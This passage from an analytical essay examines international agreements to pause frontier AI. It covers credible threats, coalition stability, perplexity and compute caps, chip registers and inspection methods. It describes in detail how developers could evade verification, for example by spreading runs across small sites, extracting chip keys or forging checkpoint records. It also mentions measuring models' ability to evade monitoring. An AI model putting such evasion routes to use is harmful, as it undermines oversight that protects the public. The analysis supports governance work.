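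The least worried party's beliefs matter more here than the public's. If Cedar's engineers are sure they have solved the control problem, Cedar will be tempted to break the agreement, even though they may be wrong.

But fear of catastrophe also weakens the threat to retaliate. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between a leading country and a follower. If the leader discovers that the follower has secretly resumed work, it will restart its own programme only if regaining its position is worth the added danger. Gan borrowed a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which an immediate race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting. Its threat to restart is therefore not *credible*, meaning that others have no reason to believe it, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower.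 The threat starts to work only after about six months of safety research during the pause, when a race has become survivable enough. The agreement can then last for about four months, until monitoring costs more than the parties will pay.

Gan's payoffs are invented, so its figures in months mean little, but real agreements would face the same conflict. When people find a technology more frightening, they are less inclined to cheat but also less willing to respond to cheating by racing. An agreement whose only punishment is racing is therefore fragile in some of the situations where people most want an agreement. Penalties that do not endanger the party imposing them would help.

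As critics argue, retaliation alone can't hold back a party that expects a secret run to win the race safely, but they haven't shown that any party has good reason to expect this.

### What rivals know about one another

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early mathematical model of how dangerous the AI race is when there is no agreement or the agreement collapses. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

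*Enmity* measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team gains by cutting corners. With the maximum set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
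|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger in this model, and surprisingly, so does knowing more about capabilities. When capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival close behind reduces its precautions to stay ahead. With enmity at 1, its safety level equals the size of its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A team that knows nothing about its position has less reason to take that risk. Armstrong and colleagues noted that when enmity is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own, but complete ignorance was never more dangerous than either.

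This seems to clash with Fudenberg and Koh's advice that firms should reveal their internal progress, but the two models describe different situations. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, have no agreement and cannot punish anyone, so they use information only to decide how hard to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can also use information to respond to a broken agreement, and that ability keeps both firms from breaking it.

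The parties could try to verify compliance without revealing capabilities. Birch needs to know whether Alder has exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP, but not how good Alder's models are. Keeping that from Birch may also make everyone safer if the agreement later fails.

### When one party is growing stronger

All of this assumes that complying would not change the parties' relative strength. If one of them is about to become much stronger, an agreement can fail even when nobody has cheated and everybody has the facts.

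Fearon called this a commitment problem and illustrated it with Germany and Russia before the First World War. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even without invading Germany, a stronger Russia could press its interests in the Balkans and force Austria to give way. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a German attack in the meantime. But both sides could see that Russia would be tempted to push harder once it was stronger, so the promise would not have been credible. Fearon thought this made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

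Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when such a bargain must fail. To illustrate his model, suppose Alder and Cedar, each backed by its government, are dividing benefits from AI worth 100 a month. Either can force a showdown that permanently settles who controls the technology but destroys a fifth of the benefits. Each would have an even chance of winning today, so a showdown is worth 40 a month to Cedar, half of the remaining 80.

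Next month Alder will finish a system that raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent. From then on it could expect 64 a month from a showdown, so it will not settle for less, and Cedar will get at most 36. To keep the peace, Alder can also offer Cedar all of this month's 100. With d at 0.95, Cedar can then get at most 100 + 0.95 × 36/0.05 = 784 by waiting, but it can expect 40/0.05 = 800 from a showdown now.

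So Cedar acts, even though an equal split would have given each party 50 a month instead of 40. Cedar knows that Alder would agree to an equal split today and abandon it next month. Alder knows this too, and can't change it by making a stronger promise.

If Alder's chance were going to rise only to 70 per cent, Cedar would wait, because Cedar could then count on 44 a month. Cedar would also wait if the rise to 80 per cent took six months in equal steps, since Alder would have several months to compensate it. Both the size and the speed of the shift matter because, under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the surplus the parties save by not fighting.

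Alder can't solve the problem just by promising to share what it wins. Suppose it promises Cedar 50 a month forever. Once its new system is running, Alder can get away with paying 36, so keeping its word costs it 14 a month. Cedar should therefore treat the promise as worth 36. If Alder gained such a decisive lead that it was certain to win a showdown without losses, Cedar could count on nothing. A promise to share the benefits of superintelligence is thus least credible when it would be worth the most. Alder's directors may sincerely intend to keep it, but Cedar would be relying on their goodwill and their successors'.

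Fearon suggested solving this problem by handing over some of the sources of strength before the shift happens. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, so that the rivals had less reason to attack. Alder could likewise give Cedar chips or access to its models now, instead of promising money later. But the chips that would reassure Cedar about the future would also make it easier for Cedar to exceed the cap.

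A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's reasoning to states and argues that pre-emptive war is a significant risk as one of them approaches superintelligence. Declining powers often accept their decline, however. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, although a Soviet bomb was bound to end its nuclear monopoly. But a state facing a rival's superintelligence might expect to lose the ability to defend itself, which the United States did not.

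### How fast could power shift?

During a pause, the balance of power can shift even if everyone keeps the agreement and the gap between the parties' models stays the same. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind. If it cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the stopped leader, because it makes most of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas and has fewer left to pick up as it gets closer. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7.

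How much monitoring the parties need depends on how much time they have left to respond. At the start of Gan's pause, a 32 per cent chance of catching the follower in time is enough to deter it, because it would lose so much if caught, although an attempt would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. As the window shrinks, the same deterrence requires faster and more expensive monitoring. In the example, monitoring stops being worth the expense after about 19 months. If it costs half as much, the agreement lasts nearly 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts.

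Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. This is awkward for Alder and Birch, which are nearly level. It also means a two-year cap among all three might need stricter monitoring in its second year than in its first.

These dates depend on assumptions, including that compute doubles every six months and that every report of cheating is true. Gan also treats the moment the follower overtakes the frozen leader as decisive. In the same simulation, though, the leader could pause for the full 36 months, restart, and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Whether a temporary lead is decisive depends on what its holder can do while it lasts.

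In April 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. A developer had gained a significant offensive ability from one model, and outsiders learned of it because the developer told them. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors. This makes it more plausible that a developer with a better model could use it to increase its lead, though the figure does not mean that progress is five times faster, because writing code is only part of AI research.

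Other evidence suggests that a lead may not last. American laboratories and officials worry about Chinese models with freely available weights, which Axios reports are closing the gap. If rivals can catch up within months of learning what is possible, few leads will be decisive. A cheater needs to gain ground quickly and then keep it, and the events of 2026 are better evidence that a developer can do the first than the second.

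A six-month detection lag, which is comfortably short in the first example above, would be too long if AI took over most of the research. In the scenario that Gan borrowed, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but the second half of that advance takes only about three months. A cheater could start at the halfway point and finish before anyone noticed.

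## Getting enough parties to join and stay

A developer that never signed the cap can exceed it openly. Suppose a fourth company, Dogwood, stays out and trains above 10²⁷ FLOP while Alder, Birch and Cedar hold back. Dogwood would be a *free rider*, benefiting from whatever safety the others' restraint provides without restraining itself. The agreement would do more good if Dogwood joined. But the more developers join, the more an outsider gains from their restraint, so members become more tempted to leave and let the others carry on.

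### Ten developers, three members

Economists have studied this problem mostly through environmental treaties, which no third party can enforce. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which coalitions of countries would hold together on their own. He called a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

*Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) sets out a simple version of the model, which can be illustrated with ten identical AI developers. Each developer that holds back gives all ten, including itself, a gain of 2, but loses 5 by doing so. No developer would hold back alone, since it would lose 5 to gain 2. If all ten held back, each would get 20 − 5 = 15. If only the members of a coalition of size s hold back, each member gets 2s − 5 and each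 outsider gets 2s.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 | – | 18 |

Only the coalition of three is stable. If one of the three left, the remaining two would lose 1 each and give up, so the leaver would get 0 instead of 1. An outsider that joined the three would drop from 6 to 3. In a coalition of ten, a member can leave and get 18 instead of 15, because the other nine still get 13 each and have no reason to stop. The next member can reason the same way, and so on until three remain. The ten developers then get 45 in total, compared with 150 if all of them had stayed.

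In general, the stable coalition is the smallest one whose members at least break even, so its size depends on the cost of restraint divided by the benefit. If restraint cost 19 instead of 5, all ten would join, but each would gain only 1. If it cost 2.5, only two would join, although full cooperation would be worth 17.5 to each. McEvoy and Stranlund credit Barrett with the gloomy result that cooperation is widest when it is needed least. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that the number of countries that can sustain cooperation varies by problem, from fewer than three to as many as 200.

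Letting countries choose how much to hold back helps only a little. In an example published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, ten countries decide how far to cut pollution, and members cut more as their coalition grows. The stable coalition again has three members. It raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. Members punish a departure by cutting less, but in a large group one departure does the others little harm, so they are willing to punish it only lightly.

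All this assumes that members comply. McEvoy and Stranlund found that having to pay an inspector to catch cheats makes the stable coalition larger. In the example with ten developers, if inspections cost each member 2, a coalition of three would no longer break even and the stable number would rise to four. If they cost each member more than 15, no coalition would be worth forming.

### Where AI differs from pollution

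Real developers differ from one another, unlike the ten in the model. A stable coalition of three is a poor result among 200 countries, but it might cover most frontier AI work, which is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. If either the United States or China left, the other would have little reason to continue, so either could end the agreement by leaving, as could any member of the three-developer coalition.

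In the model, each developer's restraint also adds 2, whatever the others do. With superintelligence, one reckless project might cause the disaster that nine careful ones avoided, and the restraint of those nine would then be worth much less than the 18 it adds in the model. This gives frontier developers another reason to stay once all of them have joined, because leaving would make the others' restraint less valuable. It also lets a reluctant developer demand large concessions for joining.

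The model is too optimistic about AI because the only gain it includes from leaving is avoiding the burden of restraint. If Alder left, it would also gain a lead over Birch and Cedar. The three-developer coalition holds because the other two can cancel a leaver's gain by giving up restraint too, but that response fails if the leaver already has a decisive lead.

### Making each signature count

Many treaties take effect only once enough countries have ratified them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the CFCs that were destroying the ozone layer, required at least eleven ratifications from countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. If the ten developers agree that none of them has to hold back until all ten have signed, each gets 15 by signing and 0 by refusing, so all of them sign.

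Such a clause works only if the others would stay out without the last signature. Nine developers could ignore their own clause and still get 13 each. If the tenth expects them to do that, it will refuse to sign and collect 18. If the nine do stick to the clause, one holdout can block the whole agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, needs ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force.

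So the clause should name the parties whose absence would make the others race. A rule that the cap begins only when both Alder and Birch have signed is credible, because Alder will not hold back while Birch trains freely. Requiring a signature from a company too small to reach 10²⁷ FLOP would give that company a veto for no benefit. A clause about signing does not keep anyone in afterwards unless the agreement also lapses when a named party leaves.

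### "I will if you will"

A party can also offer to restrain itself if others do, without waiting for a treaty. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected to slow or halt its own work for a time if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. The offer depended on verification systems that did not yet exist. Anthropic argued that one laboratory could stop immediately, but that this would mostly change which laboratory was ahead.

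Conditional promises can all be sincere and still fail to stop anyone. If Alder will stop once Birch and Cedar have stopped, and they say the same, all three keep training while they wait. They need a common date, a common definition of stopping and someone to judge whether the conditions are met. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates, but its own offer included none of these.

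Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) took a harsher view and found Anthropic only vaguely willing to take part. Shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion, Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. It published the offer three days later and released two new models five days after that. Fudan's researchers thought the warnings also served as an advertisement to investors, and cited analysts who expected a pause to protect Anthropic's position by making it harder for new competitors to enter the market. They also pointed to Anthropic's work for American intelligence agencies.

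The new models did not break the offer, since nobody had met its conditions. But a sincere company and a bluffing one would have acted the same way that month, so the offer can be tested only when rivals accept it. The Fudan analysis suggests it may be hard to persuade Chinese developers to accept.

Anthropic could make the offer more believable by naming the rivals, the trigger and the consequences of cheating. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, pointed out that commitments, duties to notify and penalties for defection would also prove an illegal agreement between competitors. He thought the companies could more easily defend an arrangement in which each contracts separately with the same auditor. A company that pauses entirely on its own runs little antitrust risk.

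### Paying parties to join

Members can try to pay an outsider to join. When a fourth developer joins the coalition of three, the newcomer loses 3 and the existing members gain 2 each, so they could pay it 3 and still come out ahead. But any of the four could then leave and get 6. Persuading all of them to stay would take 24, and together they have 12. So payments enlarge a coalition only if the payers are committed to staying or the money comes from outside the coalition.

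Payments make more sense when parties differ. From 1990, rich countries paid into a Montreal Protocol fund that covered poorer countries' extra costs of giving up CFCs. The rich countries had more to gain from protecting the ozone layer and could afford to pay without wanting to leave the agreement. In an AI agreement, the equivalent might be access to chips or to approved models for countries that have few of their own.

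### Penalties on outsiders

The Montreal Protocol also made it expensive to stay out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them. The import ban came to cover products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Every UN member state eventually joined. The trade restrictions were not the only reason, because substitutes were becoming available and the US government estimated that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone. Joining did not stop all cheating. McEvoy and Stranlund noted that customs officers frequently intercepted banned CFCs.

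In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a similar design for carbon emissions. In his simple model, ten equal countries would split into five pairs if there were no penalties, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level. In his club, members adopt a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. His calculations suggested that a fairly low tariff would bring in most countries if the carbon price was no higher than $50. He described the club as an idealised blueprint. The Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club* doubted that members could easily agree on a price.

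Nordhaus called a tariff an external penalty because it comes from outside the original game. Birch's threat to start racing if Cedar does is internal, and carrying it out would endanger Birch too. A country that imposes a tariff loses some trade but does not bring a catastrophe any closer, so its threat is easier to believe.

In the ten-developer example, a leaver always saves 5 and loses 2, so any penalty above 3 is enough to keep everyone in. But the size of a penalty usually depends on how many members impose it. Suppose each member can impose a penalty of 0.5 on each outsider without losing anything itself. With seven members, nobody gains by leaving and the other three developers want to join. With six, a member would do better outside, and the coalition shrinks back to three. A small coalition therefore can't grow just by punishing outsiders. It has to start above the tipping point,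 or include members with enough influence to bring in the others it needs to get there.

The same penalties are less of a deterrent to a state that expects to win the AI race. A tariff large enough to persuade a state to adopt a carbon price would not persuade it to give up a chance at a decisive lead. The United States has also restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so threatening to cut off chips now adds less pressure. Offering to relax the restrictions might be more effective.

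### Starting with the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty around these incentives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would make the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that governs the coalition. Other powerful states could join the council later, and any country could join the agreement.

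The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is a thousand times lower than the cap that Alder, Birch and Cedar agreed to, and it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

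A lower compute limit needs a broader coalition because more parties could exceed it. At the speeds used earlier for the H100, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100,000 chips more than nine months, which few organisations could manage. A run of 10²⁴ would take 1,000 chips about a month. Those chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which many companies and most governments could afford. With only 16 chips, the same run would take about five years, which helps to explain why the draft sets such a small limit on unmonitored hardware.

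Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an American-Chinese pause with no enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years. They proposed offering other countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and sanctioning those that refused. In a later post, MIRI added bans on importing AI services from non-members and proposed that the founding states pay most of the early cost of monitoring, because that cost is heaviest for small countries.

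Chips are the most useful inducement, since members can withhold them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. A coalition of the United States, China and their close partners could leave an outsider with ageing chips and no way to replace them. Scher and colleagues at MIRI conceded that outsiders could still attract researchers and look for algorithms that need fewer chips. Their plan is weakest at the start, because nothing in it can force the United States and China to sign, and they acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

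The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, also begins with a deal between the two superpowers. The deal, which the project calls Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, membership would grow to include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the others could verify what those companies did.

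*A short summary of AI 2040* says Plan A would also make frontier companies publish their algorithms. That would help developers that are behind, but it gives a country no reason to join, because it can read published research without joining. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objected that the scenario's claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy" assumed away a whole set of political conflicts. The claim is most plausible for countries that depend on the founders for chips and trade, and least plausible for a country that could build its own chips.

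### Starting without them

In another proposal, *middle powers*, countries too weak to win the race, would form a coalition first and then press the superpowers to join. Their treaty would take effect once the signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The European Union and India together would just about qualify. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and imports of AI services. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, they would impose sanctions and eventually full economic isolation. Members would agree on a list of penalties and commit to imposing them together, so that an outsider could not retaliate against one member alone.

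This plan fits how tipping points work, because no member has to bear the cost of sanctions until the coalition has some weight. It is doubtful that 20 per cent is enough. Washington or Beijing could offer individual members favourable terms to leave, and most middle powers depend on one or the other for trade or defence. The plan acknowledges that even complete isolation may not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach. It therefore calls for the coalition to form early, while superintelligence still looks distant.

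### Could one country slow down alone?

If the leader could safely slow down by itself, it would not have to wait for a coalition. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested ways for the American government to slow the country's AI development. It could order a temporary pause. It could make companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, which would leave little for building better models. Or it could bar them from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research. The most ambitious option was to limit the risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors.

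The group put the American lead at four to eight months. It estimated that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn from American algorithms and train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called *distillation*. If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again. An international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time.

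*America First*, a newsletter essay from the same summer, argued that if Chinese progress depends on public American models, slowing those models might slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. The essay acknowledged that this was speculation and that Chinese laboratories had pioneered several techniques that American ones now use.

MIRI thinks that if only the leader halted, the halt would almost certainly be too short, because alignment may take years to solve. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) argues that a global pause could not be achieved without Beijing. He thinks the American lead comes mainly from better access to compute, an advantage China is determined to erase.

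These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern pauses of different lengths. Six months and a year are both plausible guesses at how long the United States could pause, but both are far too short to wait for a solution to alignment. A pause of a few months could still be useful for improving security or setting up inspections. It could also serve as an opening offer, with the United States pausing first and extending the pause only if China joins. This avoids a deadlock in which every party waits for another to stop, but the United States would lose part of its lead if China refused.

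The case for a longer pause depends on how much Chinese developers could do without American models to learn from. *America First* suggested measuring how much of each new foreign model derives from public American ones. A developer that mostly copies would slow down soon after the leader did, whereas one held back mainly by a lack of chips would keep advancing as it got more.

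## Checking compliance: chips, data centres and models

Each developer that joins needs a way to learn whether the others are complying. Inspectors can check a limit only if it applies to something they can count or measure. They could not check a ban on "dangerous models", because Alder and Cedar could honestly disagree about which models are dangerous. The parties could instead limit the number of chips each may own, the FLOP used in a training run, what a finished model can do, or its score on an agreed measure of progress.

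### What should the limit measure?

Chips are the easiest of these to check because they are physical objects made in a few factories. But the same chip can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, so counting chips reveals little about what their owner is building. A FLOP limit is closer to what worries the parties, but a computation leaves few traces once it is over. A model's danger comes from its capabilities, which are the hardest to measure reliably.

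A FLOP limit can also be too high to restrain frontier development. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. This information comes from Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). All of these models would have complied with the 10²⁷ cap, using less than a tenth of the compute it allows. To hold back the frontier, Alder, Birch and Cedar will have to set their cap much lower, which will make it harder to verify.

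### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting models' *perplexity* scores instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) traced most of the intelligence of modern AI to *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it has learned to do this. Testers give the model a text it has never seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that came next. The average of −ln p over the text is the log-perplexity, also called the *loss*, and a lower number is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

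Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored roughly 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expected further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wanted developers to agree on limits that none of them would cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, but he did not propose a figure for the first limit. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

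Developers may have little time to choose a figure. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer's score would fall from 0.80 to 0.70 in about four and a half years at the old rate and in less than eight months at the new one.

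Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details. One drawback is that loss ignores *reinforcement learning*, the second stage of training, in which the model practises tasks and software rewards good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

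Kaplan also objects that a developer could very easily get around the limit by making its loss worse without weakening its model. Another objection is that if the parties limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

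Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, gave a crude example of gaming the score. A model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z has infinite loss, though it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but to spot subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

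Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare, because companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one developer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the first model scores 0.80, while the second scores 0.64 and has already crossed a limit of 0.70. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, and Larsen and colleagues thought a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared test text.

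Gaming is the more serious problem. A perplexity limit can constrain a party that wants to cheat only if auditors can read its training code, and with that access they could check a FLOP cap as well. Perplexity would therefore be more useful alongside other limits than in place of them. Kaplan suggested also tracking a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues had similar reservations but still favoured a perplexity limit as a start, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance.

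### Counting the chips

Most verification plans begin with chips, because a large run needs so many. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one H100 performs roughly 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. The table shows how many H100s it would take to finish a secret run in that time, and how much power they would draw at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. For the last column, suppose that Cedar has a million registered chips and secretly moves some of them elsewhere for the run. The column shows how many chips inspectors must pick at random from the register and check in person to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

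| Secret run | Chips for 90 days | Power | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 megawatts | 8 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | 93 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | 930 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | 9,300 |

To reach the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, Cedar would have to divert about a third of its chips, and a handful of spot checks would expose the diversion. Reaching the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in the same time would take only 320 chips, which would fit in 40 ordinary servers and draw about as much power as a large office building. An honest operator with a million chips might lose track of that many through breakdowns and clerical errors, so missing chips would prove very little. If Cedar spread the work over a year, it would need only about 80 chips.

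These checks need a complete register to sample from. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed, with inspectors confirming the owner and location of a random sample. Owners of small quantities could be exempt. New chips would be easier to register than those already in use, because so few factories can make them. The paper cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. Inspectors could trace many of the chips already in use, but at first nobody would be sure of the total.

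In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. The main obstacle is political, because a government has to let foreigners in.

Verifiers could also check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond through optical fibre, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. However, an owner who extracted the key could use another device to reply from the approved location while the chip worked elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart expected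 that chips would need better protection against tampering before states could rely on this method.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

A register covers only the chips entered in it, so inspectors would also look for undeclared data centres. A site that draws 450 megawatts needs heavy power lines and cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph the construction and detect the heat. Intelligence agencies can do this today without anyone's permission. But a picture of a large, hot building does not prove that it contains AI chips, let alone that anyone is using them to break a rule. To confirm either, someone has to go inside or get the information from someone who has been there.

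Baker and colleagues rated satellite images, financial audits and suppliers' records as supplements, because a determined state could get around each of them, for example by building underground or under cover of another industry. But concealment requires unusual contractors and more people who know the secret, which makes other forms of detection more likely.

Scher and Thiergart likewise preferred tracking chips to searching for buildings. Developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites, and a rule against large runs would give cheaters a reason to do so. The 32,000 chips in the table could be split among a hundred sites of 320 chips each, none of which would stand out in satellite images. Harack and colleagues made what they called a pessimistic assumption, that scattered training would lose almost no efficiency. If that assumption proves correct, satellites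 will be most useful against parties that are in a hurry or careless.

### What are the declared chips doing?

Cedar would not need a hidden site if it could carry out the forbidden run in a data centre that inspectors know about. To rule this out, Baker and colleagues suggested that each party declare what its chips have computed. Inspectors would then check that the declared jobs happened and that they account for nearly all of the chips' time.

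Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves the model's state at regular intervals, and the inspectors rerun a random selection of intervals on hardware that both sides trust to see whether they get approximately the same result. If the developer forged 1 per cent of the intervals, rerunning 300 random intervals would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the forgery. In a run with 10,000 intervals, that would take 3 per cent of the original computation. Baker and colleagues warned that a developer might be able to fabricate records that pass this test without doing the work, and that researchers need further tests to catch such fabrications.

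To detect undeclared jobs, which rerunning declared ones can't reveal, inspectors could install power meters and compare the electricity the chips used with what the declared jobs should have needed. They could also attach *network taps*, devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips. Both can be added to chips already in use, but precise measurement might take one device per chip, or millions in total. The strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips.

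Small amounts of unexplained computing can add up to a breach. Suppose Alder runs a million chips and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of their work. In 90 days, the other 5 per cent comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well under the cap of 10²⁷. Over the two years of the agreement it comes to 1.3 × 10²⁷, enough to exceed the cap if Alder used all of it on one slow run. Inspectors therefore have to keep a running total of the work they couldn't explain, rather than starting again from zero each quarter.

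A cheaper approach is to make large training runs impractical. Chips training one model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chip running a model to answer customers' questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart proposed grouping chips into islands of, say, 128, with fast connections within each island and very slow ones to the outside. They thought this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. By the arithmetic above, an island of 128 chips could perform 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days and would need more than seven months to reach even MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. The drawback is that these chips could not be used for large runs that the agreement allowed.

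The most precise records could come from the chips themselves, if they kept signed logs of what they ran. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough. They cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in the relevant security technologies of the chip makers Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices avoid the worst of this problem, because engineers can design them for security alone.

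All these methods bring inspectors close to the code and data that a developer most wants to protect, and this problem needs its own solutions.

### Testing the finished models

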